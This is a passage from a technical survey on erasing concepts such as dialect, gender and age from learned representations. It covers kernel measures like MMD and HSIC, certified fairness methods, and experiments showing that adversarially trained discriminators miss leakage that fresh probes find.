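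Counting how often each value occurs works for three values, but for continuous vectors it puts the distance at 1 even between groups with the same distribution, because two samples normally share no points. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) notes that this estimate may not approach the true distance no matter how much data there is. The paper studies a kernel-based distance that is much easier to estimate.

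### Kernels and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity score for two vectors. It equals the inner product of two lists of features, one computed from each vector, and the lists may be infinitely long. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²), is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the width s.

Averaging the feature lists over a whole group gives the group's mean embedding. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the mean embeddings of two groups. Nobody has to write out the features to compute it, because its square depends only on average similarities:

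$$MMD^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that the MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The product k(x, x′) = xx′ is not characteristic because its only feature is x itself, which makes the MMD the difference between the group means. That difference is zero for the earlier pair of normal groups, with standard deviations 1 and 2, although the best probe is right 66.1 percent of the time. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within the narrow group, 0.333 within the wide group and 0.408 between them. The squared MMD is then 0.094, so this kernel detects the difference in spread.

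Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ is characteristic exactly when the support of its Fourier transform is the whole space. Roughly, this means that the kernel responds to differences at every frequency. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both meet this condition.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed HSIC as a measure of dependence between two variables. In erasure these are the representation and the concept. HSIC is the MMD between the real distribution of pairs and the distribution the pairs would have if representation and concept were independent. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, define it this way, while Akbari and colleagues use the square. The usual estimate from n examples is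 of the square:

$$\widehat{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

K is the n × n table of similarities between representations. L is the matching table for the concept labels, for instance with 1 for two examples that share a label and 0 otherwise. H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n, and multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The trace then multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of the centred label table and adds up the products. If there are two labels with equally many examples, the centred entries are +½ for pairs that share a label and −½ for the rest. The estimate is therefore large when representations that share a label are more alike than those that do not.

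With one tweet at each point, the earlier dialect example has African-American English at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Standard American English at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Under a Gaussian kernel of width 1, each vector has similarity 1 to itself, 0.018 to the other vector in its dialect and 0.135 to each vector in the other dialect. The 8 same-label entries of K add up to 4.07 and the 8 different-label entries to 1.08. The estimate is half the difference divided by n² = 16, or 0.093. With the plain inner product as the kernel, both sums and the estimate are zero, which is consistent with linear probes failing on these points.

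*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) states that when the product of the two kernels is characteristic for pairs, HSIC is zero only under independence. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, showed that a test based on HSIC works under the weaker condition that each kernel is characteristic for its own variable. The 0-or-1 kernel on the labels and a Gaussian kernel on the representation together meet this condition.

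If the population value of HSIC is zero under these conditions, the total variation distance is also zero. Then no probe can beat chance, even one that doesn't use kernels, such as a decision tree or neural network.

### What a small estimate leaves open

The guarantee weakens quickly when HSIC is small but not zero. With two equal groups and the 0-or-1 label kernel, the squared HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD, so the argument is easier to follow with the MMD. For any function g that the kernel's features can express,

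$$\left|\mathbb{E}_P\,g-\mathbb{E}_Q\,g\right|\le \|g\|\,MMD(P,Q)$$

The norm ‖g‖ is large for functions that vary sharply, so a small MMD limits what smooth probes can recover but not what sharply varying ones can. Similarly, a fooled neural discriminator limits only the probes that a network with small weights can approximate.

Two striped distributions illustrate the loophole. P is a standard normal density multiplied by 1 + sin(10x), and Q is the same density multiplied by 1 − sin(10x). The higher density alternates between P and Q in bands about 0.3 wide. Their total variation distance is 0.64, so a probe that classifies by band is right 82 percent of the time. Yet with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD if they differ at a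 high enough frequency.

The error in an estimate of the MMD shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so distinguishing this value from zero would take on the order of 10¹⁴ examples. A better estimator will not help much, since Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that no estimator of MMD or HSIC can improve on that rate in general.

A narrower kernel would detect the stripes, and at width 0.1 the MMD rises to 0.29. But the developer doesn't know the right width in advance. In high dimensions, a very narrow kernel gives almost every pair of distinct vectors a similarity near zero. K then approaches the identity matrix, and for two equal groups the HSIC estimate approaches 1/(2n) whatever the vectors contain.

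Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, used HSIC to test whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. A non-significant result may still mean that the sample was too small or the kernel too wide. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that any dependence is smooth, because a search over functions of unbounded norm could find one that links the representation to the concept in a finite sample even if the two are independent. Erasers that minimise HSIC rely on the same assumption.

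### Certificates for every probe

A certificate is an upper bound on what any classifier can recover, together with the probability that the bound holds. To get one, researchers have restricted the encoder so that they can compute or estimate the best probe.

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) compute the best probe from densities. They train a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network with a known formula for how it stretches space. Given the density of a group's inputs, this formula yields the density of its representations. At each point, the best probe chooses the group with the higher density. They then measure how well this probe does on samples. By their sample-size formula, with 3,500 examples from each group, the true distance between the groups' representations exceeds the measured one by at most 0.05,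 or 2.5 points of balanced accuracy, at 95 percent confidence.

The weak point is that Balunović and colleagues have to estimate the input densities. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the truth, the real distance can exceed the computed one by 0.1, which adds 5 points to the bound on accuracy. They concede that checking the quality of the estimates is often intractable. On the Adult census data, their computed limit for predicting gender was 61.1 percent, and their trained attack reached 59.6 percent. On a representation from an adversarial method, classifiers from the family it was trained against reached only 50.0 percent, but another classifier reached 85.2 percent after a simple preprocessing step. All their data were tabular, and they warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, especially in high dimensions. The encoder also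 needs to know each person's group.

In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) asked when an audit on finite data can reveal the true gap. Suppose a representation takes a million equally likely values, each assigned to one of two groups by a coin toss. The value determines the group, so the best probe is always right. But an auditor with 10,000 labelled examples has seen at most 1 percent of the values and has to guess the rest, so its expected accuracy on new examples is about 50.5 percent.

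Gitiaux and Rangwala measure this danger with the chi-squared mutual information between input and representation. This quantity is K − 1 for an encoder with K possible outputs, and it can be infinite for an encoder that is one-to-one on continuous inputs. They show that in the infinite case, there is a data distribution for which the true gap is 1 but every auditor measures 0.

Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every vector, which blurs neighbouring values together and makes the information finite. Let R be the length of the longest vector, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and n₀ and n₁ the group sizes in the sample. They use an auditor that estimates the two densities and compares them, and prove that its gap falls short of the true one by an expected amount of at most

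$$2\exp\left(\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension, but it depends heavily on the noise level σ. With σ equal to R and 10,000 examples per group, the bound is 0.066, or about 3 points of accuracy. With σ equal to a third of R, reaching the same bound requires 30 million examples per group.

Much less noise was enough in their experiments. On synthetic data in which each group forms a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, an adversarially trained auditor measured a gap of 0.05 without noise, but a fresh network measured 0.79. With noise, the figures were 0.08 and 0.13, but the error in reconstructing the inputs rose from 0.09 to 1.19. On small images of shapes, the noise did not hurt reconstruction, and the auditor measured 0.14 and the fresh network 0.20. In both cases the noise made the audit far more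 accurate, though its estimate was still slightly too low to be a true upper bound.

Jovanović and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by allowing only a small number of representations. Their FARE encoder is a decision tree that sorts inputs into cells and gives every input in a cell the same vector. The best probe then depends only on the share of each group in each cell. For every cell, they compute an exact confidence interval for this share and use the endpoint that gives the attacker the higher accuracy. They average these accuracies over the cells and add a margin for uncertainty about how common each cell is. The resulting upper bound on accuracy holds with 95 percent confidence for any classifier and any data distribution, as long as the examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

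On one set of health records where the concept was age, the FARE certificate limited the gap to 39.1 percent, so no probe could exceed a balanced accuracy of 69.6 percent. Jovanović and colleagues measured a gap of 26.2 percent with an ordinary classifier. They then trained 24 others on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded the certified limit. On the main tasks, the coarse representation reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 points compared with unprotected data. The loss was often larger when they reused the vectors for tasks not used in training.

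*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap a user would want to allow. Its method, FRG, aims for tighter certificates. The user sets the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder, then a separate adversary on the encoder's output, and uses held-out data to compute a confidence bound on the adversary's gap. If the bound is too high, FRG returns no representation. In 20 runs at each setting on three datasets, its violation rate stayed within the allowed 10 percent.

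The proof behind FRG assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments use a trained network. Using a trained network gives up the main advantage of FARE, whose bound also covers better adversaries.

*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead penalises distance covariance, another measure of dependence that is zero only under independence. It proves an upper bound on the dependence left in the learned representation and extends the bound to classifiers trained later. For a fixed penalty, the bound falls with more data towards the dependence of an ideal reference representation, which may not be zero.

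### What perfect erasure has to discard

A deterministic map that never sends two inputs to the same output removes no information. An attacker can invert it and apply the best probe for the original input, so the total variation distance is the same before and after. This applies to rotations, rescalings and invertible networks, and to an eraser that moves a finite set of word vectors but keeps them all distinct, because a lookup table can still identify every word. An attacker with little data may be unable to learn the inverse, as with the million random values, but this is a limit on the attacker and can disappear with more examples.

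The argument does not apply to fair normalizing flows because they use a different map for each group. Each map is one-to-one, but inputs from different groups can be mapped to the same vector. Balunović and colleagues give an example in which one group forms clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3) and the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task is to tell whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Flipping both signs for the second group makes the distributions identical, and the sign of the first coordinate still predicts the task label almost perfectly.

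How much can survive in general? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) answers this for representations with finitely many values, where no value occurs in more than one group. If an eraser output Z is independent of the concept A, the information it keeps about the original representation X satisfies

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. Suppose X has four equally likely values, two in each of two groups. X then carries two bits, one of which identifies the group. An eraser can pair each value in one group with a different value in the other and send both to the same output. This removes the bit that identifies the group and keeps the other bit.

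This pairing works because the two groups have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The only deterministic eraser that hides the group sends everything to a single point. A random eraser can hide the group and still keep some information. It leaves the even group unchanged. In the uneven group, it always sends the rare value to the second output, and it sends the common value to the first output with probability 5/9 and to the second with probability 4/9. Both outputs then have probability one half in each group. This eraser keeps 0.55 bits, compared with an upper limit of 0.73.

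*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a method for choosing such random maps and tests it on GloVe word vectors and 3,072-dimensional OpenAI text embeddings. The method has the same limitation as fair normalizing flows, because its guarantee requires the true distributions, which have to be estimated from samples for real embeddings.

Independence can also cost accuracy on the task, even for an ideal eraser with unlimited data. Suppose the true task label is positive for a share π₀ of one group and π₁ of the other. A classifier that sees only an erased representation must predict positive at the same rate r in both groups. Within a group, the predicted share differs from the true share by the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives, and the error rate is the sum of the two. The error rate in each group is therefore at least the distance between r and the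 true share, so that

$$e_0+e_1\ge|r-\pi_0|+|r-\pi_1|\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percent. The classifier can be perfect on the first group and wrong for 20 percent of the second, or wrong for 10 percent of each. If the groups are equally large, accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent. For the tweets whose mood predicts their dialect with 80 percent accuracy, the base rates are 0.8 and 0.2 if the moods are equally common. Erasing dialect perfectly would then limit accuracy on mood to 70 percent.

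Partial erasure relaxes the bound by exactly the distance that remains. The rates of positive predictions can differ between groups by at most the total variation distance, so

$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|-TV(P,Q)$$

In the example with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a classifier can be perfect only if the distance is at least 0.2, and at a distance of 0.2 a probe can reach 60 percent accuracy.

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in task performance on five tabular datasets, after removing half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. Their strongest erasure lowered task AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19. On the Dutch dataset, task AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, while the best probe's AUROC for the concept fell from 0.77 to 0.52. None of the methods they tested achieved exact independence.

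They also tried a weaker target, independence among people with the same task label. This allows the groups to keep different base rates, and it lowered task AUROC by at most 0.03. But the representation can still reveal the concept through the task label, and on the Dutch data a probe reached 0.68. The weaker target may suit fairness, where equal error rates are often the aim, but it does not hide the concept from an attacker.

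### How much leakage a test set can detect

Even for a single probe, small leakage takes many examples to detect. Suppose the best probe for two equally large groups is right 52.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.05. An evaluator tests it on held-out examples against the chance level of 50 percent. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of examples needed is

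$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\cdot0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.525\cdot0.475}}{0.025}\right)^2\approx2{,}470$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is one percentage point, so accuracy above about 51.6 percent counts as leakage.

The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the leakage. Detecting an accuracy of 51 percent takes about 15,500 examples, and 50.1 percent takes 1.5 million. Trying several probes also requires more examples, because each probe adds a chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who tries five can test each at the 1 percent level, which raises the requirement from about 2,500 examples to 4,000.

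These figures leave out the data needed to train the probe, and they assume that training finds the best rule. If it does not, a test score near chance is weak evidence that the concept is gone. In the case of the million random values, the best probe makes no errors, but a probe trained on 10,000 examples is right only about 50.5 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 62,000 held-out examples to distinguish that accuracy from chance.

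## Experiments that retrain the same kind of classifier after adversarial training

If a discriminator is the best of its kind on representative data, a new discriminator of the same kind, trained from scratch, should in theory do no better. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in 2018 on four pairs of task and concept, and the new discriminator did better in all four.

### A fresh copy of the discriminator

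Elazar and Goldberg's encoder is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 300 hidden units. The discriminator passes the encoder's final state through a single hidden layer of 300 units, and the probe has the same architecture. They set the weight λ in the gradient reversal layer to 1.

The probe used the same 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets as the discriminator. Elazar and Goldberg describe this as the worst case for an attacker, because the encoder had learned to hide the dialect of these same tweets.

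In the sentiment task, the discriminator's accuracy soon dropped to around 50 percent and fluctuated there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0 percent, but the probe reached 56.0 percent on vectors from the same encoder. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is half a percentage point, so the probe was about 12 standard errors above chance. The probe had the same size network and the same data as the discriminator, and differed only in being trained from scratch on fixed vectors.

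In the other three pairs, the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Two of them use PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 people. Annotators had looked up each person's gender and age group. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the chance level is 50.

| Task and concept | Discriminator | Fresh probe | Probe without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 49.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
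| Mention, dialect | 53.9 | 63.1 | 71.5 |
| Mention, gender | 50.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Mention, age | 50.4 | 57.3 | 59.4 |

The last three discriminator figures are calculated from the gaps Elazar and Goldberg report between discriminator and probe accuracy. For the first pair, they list a gap of 5.0 points, but the accuracies in their text differ by 7.0.

Adversarial training cut dialect leakage by 59 percent in the sentiment task and 39 percent in the mention task, while lowering task accuracy by at most 2.7 points. It cut leakage by only 16 percent for gender and 22 percent for age, even though both discriminators were within about half a point of chance, which would have suggested that almost no information about either attribute was left.

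Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting explained the gap by training new probes on 90 percent of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10 percent. If adversarial training had removed the concept only from the encoder's representations of the training tweets, these probes should have scored near chance. Their accuracy ranged from 58.1 percent for gender to 64.3 percent for dialect in the mention task, so the concept could still be predicted from tweets the encoder had been trained on. This suggests that the gap arose because the discriminator was not the best classifier of its kind.

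### Larger, heavier and more numerous discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the discriminator while keeping the probe at 300 units. They widened its hidden layer to up to 8,000 units, varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained the encoder against several discriminators with different random starting weights. The table gives the probe's accuracy for some of these settings.

| Discriminator | Dialect (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
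|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| 500 units | 56.7 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| 2,000 units | 58.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| 8,000 units | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| λ = 5 | task not learned | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| 2 discriminators | 57.4 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| 5 discriminators | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Differences of about a point are within test noise. Widening the discriminator helped for gender, but for age only at moderate sizes. For dialect, no wider discriminator did better than the original, so a lack of capacity does not seem to have been the problem. Using five discriminators reduced leakage most consistently, but some remained in every column. The lowest figure, 53.2 percent for age at λ = 5, came with a task accuracy of 69.0 percent, compared with 74.7 percent without adversarial training.

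Stronger pressure also made training unstable. With five discriminators, the sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the discriminator's weights at regular intervals, training it before its gradients reached the encoder, adding hidden layers and adding dropout. They report that none of these changes helped, but give no figures. Combining larger networks, heavier weights and ensembles did not help either.

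The results were more erratic when 80 percent of the happy training tweets were in one dialect and 80 percent of the sad ones in the other. Without adversarial training, the probe reached 73.5 percent. The standard discriminator lowered this to 60.6, but wider ones lowered it only to between 63.8 and 69.4. The probe reached 70.8 percent with an ensemble of two discriminators and 58.6 with an ensemble of five.

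### How a discriminator can be at chance while the groups differ

A game with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let a be the offset between the two groups' means along some direction, and let w be the discriminator's weight on that direction. Either can be negative. The groups' average scores then differ by a·w, which the discriminator is trained to increase and the encoder to decrease:

$$\min_a\max_w\; a\cdot w$$

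The equilibrium is at a = 0 and w = 0, where the groups coincide and the discriminator ignores the direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\eta w,\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta a$$

$$a_{\text{new}}^2+w_{\text{new}}^2=(1+\eta^2)(a^2+w^2)$$

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so they drift slowly outward. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

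Suppose training starts at a = 1 and w = 0. The discriminator gives every example the same score, so it is at chance even though the groups are far apart. After about 16 steps the offset a is close to zero, but w has grown to 1.08, and the discriminator's gradient pushes the encoder past alignment. After about 32 steps w is close to zero again and a is −1.17. The discriminator is back at chance when the offset is largest, and a new probe trained on these vectors would quickly learn to separate the groups.

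Over a full circle, w has the right sign half the time, so the discriminator's accuracy averages to chance. An accuracy curve that fluctuates around 50 percent is therefore consistent with either circling or successful removal.

Smaller steps slow the outward drift, and having the players take turns instead of moving together removes it, but the players keep circling in both cases. Weighting the discriminator more heavily speeds up the drift, because the growth factor becomes √(1 + λη²). At λ = 5, the players move away from equilibrium by 2.5 percent per step instead of 0.5 percent. Five identical discriminators have the same effect, and ten raise the rate to 4.9 percent. This fits the instability that Elazar and Goldberg saw with large weights and large ensembles.

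The game may also explain why resetting the discriminator is unreliable. A reset sets w to zero, which ends the game if the groups coincide at that moment but changes nothing if the offset is at its largest, because w is already zero then.

*The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training* (Tong, Garipov and Jaakkola, 2020) simulates a closely related game with a logistic loss, which near equilibrium behaves like half of a·w. One point is fixed at zero, and the other moves to fool a discriminator with a single slope. The moving point reaches the fixed one, but the discriminator then drives it away again. The paper also shows that, in general, the discriminator pushes the two distributions apart even when they match exactly, unless its output is constant wherever there is data.

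Penalising steep discriminators can stop the circling, and Tong and colleagues show that training converges with such a penalty in their example. In the game above, subtracting 0.1w² from the discriminator's objective turns the outward drift of 0.5 percent a step into an inward drift of about the same size.

A real encoder has hundreds of directions and must also learn a task, and Elazar and Goldberg did not track the offset between the groups during training. A discriminator that lagged behind the encoder would leave a similar gap. Elazar and Goldberg also found signs of a more specific cause, rare words. They trained ten encoders and ten probes, and collected the tweets that at least nine probes classified correctly. The distinctive words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than those in tweets that split the probes evenly. Rare words may have received too few updates during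 training for their dialect information to disappear.

Most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the encoder, though. Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent network of another. The probe reached 67.8 percent accuracy when the word vectors came from the encoder trained against five discriminators and the recurrent network came from one trained without any. It reached 59.3 percent with the reverse combination.

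### Whether the leakage carries over to new samples

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the probes had learned general signs of gender and age or only quirks of one dataset. They retrained the PAN16 models with the original code and set aside 10,000 tweets for each concept, all by people absent from the training data. Using new people matters because each person contributed up to 1,000 tweets, and a probe that recognises someone's style can get their gender right without having learned anything about gender.

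On these new authors, the probes were 53.7 percent accurate for gender and 53.5 percent for age after adversarial training, lower than the original 58.5 and 57.3 but still significantly above chance. Barrett and colleagues then applied the same probes to two other collections of tweets and to blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy for gender ranged from 48.3 to 52.6 percent. Accuracy for age was about 50 percent on reviews and social media and 55.1 percent on blogs. They concluded that the probes relied on correlations specific to the original sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

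Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 volunteers the tweets whose authors' gender the probes had predicted most confidently. The volunteers' ratings did not differ significantly between men's and women's tweets.

We can learn little about adversarial training itself from the poor transfer, because the probes for the ordinary encoder transferred just as badly. Outside PAN16, their accuracy was between 50.3 and 51.6 percent for both concepts. Barrett and colleagues also applied existing probes to the new text instead of training new ones. An attacker with labelled blog posts could train a probe on them and might find signs of gender that a probe trained on tweets had missed.

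Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the dialect experiments. When Elazar and Goldberg applied their attack to 166,000 new tweets in the sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 56.0 to 59.7 percent. Dialect leakage therefore looks robust within its corpus, whereas gender and age leakage was small for new authors and mostly vanished in other corpora. But because the new tweets came from the same corpus, whose dialect labels depend partly on the words, the result does not show that dialect leakage would carry over to blogs or reviews. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training can fail to remove a concept.

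### Later ways to keep the discriminator strong

Researchers in domain adaptation found the same weakness. *Re-energizing Domain Discriminator with Sample Relabeling for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2021) tracked the average entropy of a discriminator's predictions on Office-31, a benchmark of photographs of office objects from different sources. Entropy is highest when the discriminator gives both domains equal probability. The average fell for about five passes through the data and then rose. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the domains stopped improving after about 15 passes.

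Rising entropy is expected as the domains become more alike, since even the best discriminator cannot tell matching domains apart. Here, however, entropy rose before the domains matched as well as they could. The proposed remedy starts once the discriminator has stopped improving for a set number of passes. In each batch, the remedy relabels as "source" the target examples that the discriminator cannot classify confidently. Training then focuses the discriminator on the target examples it can still separate, and its gradients keep moving them.

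Both the entropy and the MMD were lower with relabelling. The entropy fell partly because relabelling makes the classification problem easier, so the lower MMD is better evidence of closer alignment, though it does not rule out leakage to a newly trained probe.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, improved on ensembles of discriminators. The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, and Han and colleagues found that these members tend to learn similar features. They therefore penalized overlap between the members' hidden layers, so that each member would detect the concept differently. They tested this on the DIAL tweets with a mood classifier made of a frozen, pre-trained encoder and two trainable layers. The training data had the same 80 percent correlation between mood and dialect, and the test data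 were balanced.

| Training | Probe on last hidden layer | Probe on mood output | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 85.6 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
| One discriminator | 84.3 | 61.5 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble of three | 85.3 | 63.2 | 12.0 |
| Diverse ensemble of three | 84.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |

The last column shows how much the share of positive tweets that the model classifies correctly differs between the dialects. The diverse ensemble reduced this gap to about a quarter, and its results varied less across ten runs than those of the ordinary ensemble. It also raised accuracy on mood from 71.6 to 74.5 percent. But dialect was almost as easy to detect in the hidden layer as before, so a model can evidently come to rely less on a concept while still representing it.

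The probe was a linear classifier, which is simpler than the three-layer discriminators. It could not have reached 84 percent accuracy if those discriminators had been the best possible three-layer classifiers and still performed at chance. Han and colleagues partly blame the frozen encoder. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a method that repeatedly fits a linear classifier and projects out its direction lowered the same probe's accuracy to 66.6 percent, also starting from frozen vectors. That method targets linear probes directly, so the comparison favours it. Another possible cause is that the discriminators fell behind the main model because their learning rate was a tenth of the main model's.

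Tong and colleagues instead train a discriminator to take two examples and estimate whether they come from the same distribution. They choose the generator's objective so that its gradient is zero whenever the distributions match, whatever state the discriminator is in. A poor discriminator therefore can't undo an alignment that training has reached. It can still fail to align the distributions in the first place, because only some discriminators move them towards each other. The experiments are on image generation, so the effect on leakage to a fresh probe is an open question.

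### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still show a gap between the discriminator and a fresh probe. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six adversarially trained methods in *PASS*, using Motion Sense, a set of motion-sensor recordings. The methods alter the recordings to hide a person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. Chen and colleagues scored the classifiers on a rescaled measure of accuracy, where lower values mean the concept is better hidden.

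For gender, the methods' own discriminators scored between 0 and 18 percent, while newly trained classifiers scored between 56 and 66 percent. For identity, the discriminators scored between 0 and 7 percent and the new classifiers between 31 and 50 percent. To train such a classifier, an attacker needs only some labelled recordings and a way to run them through the method. The four methods that best fooled their own discriminators, with gender scores of 1.3 percent or less, leaked slightly more to the new classifiers than the other two. These differences are within the variation between runs, but the discriminators' scores did not predict the new classifiers' scores.

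Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, found a similar gap when they removed gender from the vectors that a face recognition system stores. In one version of their method, the jointly trained classifier stayed at or below 51.8 percent at four adversarial weights from 10 to 10,000, while a separately trained probe network reached at least 62.2 percent at each weight. This comparison is less clean than the one from 2018 because the joint classifier received a noisy sample of each representation while the probe received the mean, and the probe had an extra hidden layer.

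The final method of Öztürk and colleagues gives the classifier three training steps for every step of the transformation. It also keeps the output of the 256 most recent batches and trains the classifier on a mixture of old and new vectors. This is meant to stop the transformation from moving gender back into a direction that the classifier no longer uses, as happens on each lap of the two-number game. At one setting, the best of four kinds of probe reached at most 52.5 percent, while the vectors remained useful for recognising faces. Öztürk and colleagues attribute their advantage over other methods to the starting point of the transformation and to a term that preserves similarities between images of the same person, so it is unclear how much the stored vectors contribute.

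Other recent work has similar findings but is less informative about the discriminator. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that heavier adversarial weights usually lowered a later classifier's accuracy but did not eliminate the leakage. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested representations meant to be fair with 110,000 runs of software that automatically searches for a good classifier. They concluded that deterministic methods have serious trouble removing a concept unless they restrict their output to a limited set of values.

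Parikh and colleagues got some more encouraging results with ensembles. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and used domain-adversarial training to hide the patient's sex, with eight adversarial strengths and five random seeds. Probes still recovered sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. In a smaller exploratory study with one seed, three versions of an adversarial ensemble lowered the AUROC for sex to between 0.521 and 0.771, while the AUROC for disease fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. The strongest version met their criterion for removal on the test set but not on the development set. In the same study, compressing the representation without any discriminator gave an AUROC for sex between 0.554 and 0.803, so a low AUROC there isn't necessarily due to a discriminator.

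## Audits of aligned representations in speech, faces and medicine

The probes that Elazar and Goldberg trained on tweets shared the discriminator's architecture and training data. Real attackers can use other classifiers and more data, including data from people who were not in the encoder's training set. Researchers in speech recognition, medical imaging and face recognition have tried these variations and often found that the same vectors looked safe under one attack but leaked badly under another.

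### The proxy A-distance

Domain adaptation has its own measure for this kind of audit, the proxy A-distance. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the held-out error of a domain classifier. Their classifier is either a linear support vector machine, which divides the space with a flat boundary, or a deeper neural network. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors, so each percentage point of accuracy above 50 adds 0.04. When the examples are finished representations, the classifier is an unseen probe, because it played no part in training the encoder.

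The proxy A-distance depends on the classifier used to measure it as well as the two domains. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE, the closed-form linear eraser, to the vectors of a face recognition system. A linear probe then predicted gender with 48.0 percent balanced accuracy, and a neural network with 96.0 percent. If the two genders were the domains, the proxy A-distance would be −0.08 with the linear probe and 1.84 with the neural network. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same kind of classifier, trained in the same way.

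A high value is also much stronger evidence than a low one. Öztürk and colleagues prove this with a bound on the mutual information between the concept C and the representation R. For any probe q,

$$I(C;R)\ge H(C)-\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(C\mid R)\right]$$

The right-hand side is how much lower the probe's average loss is than that of the best constant guess. For two equally large groups, a related inequality uses the probe's balanced accuracy b to give a lower bound of 1 − h(b) bits on the information the vectors carry about group membership, where h(b) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability b. If a probe predicts gender with 96 percent accuracy, the vectors carry at least 0.76 of the one bit needed to specify it. At 62 percent accuracy the bound is only 0.04 bits, and at 50 percent it is zero. Apart from sampling error, one successful probe is enough to show that a representation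 leaks, but failed probes, however many there are, don't put an upper limit on the leakage.

### Speaker identity in speech recognition

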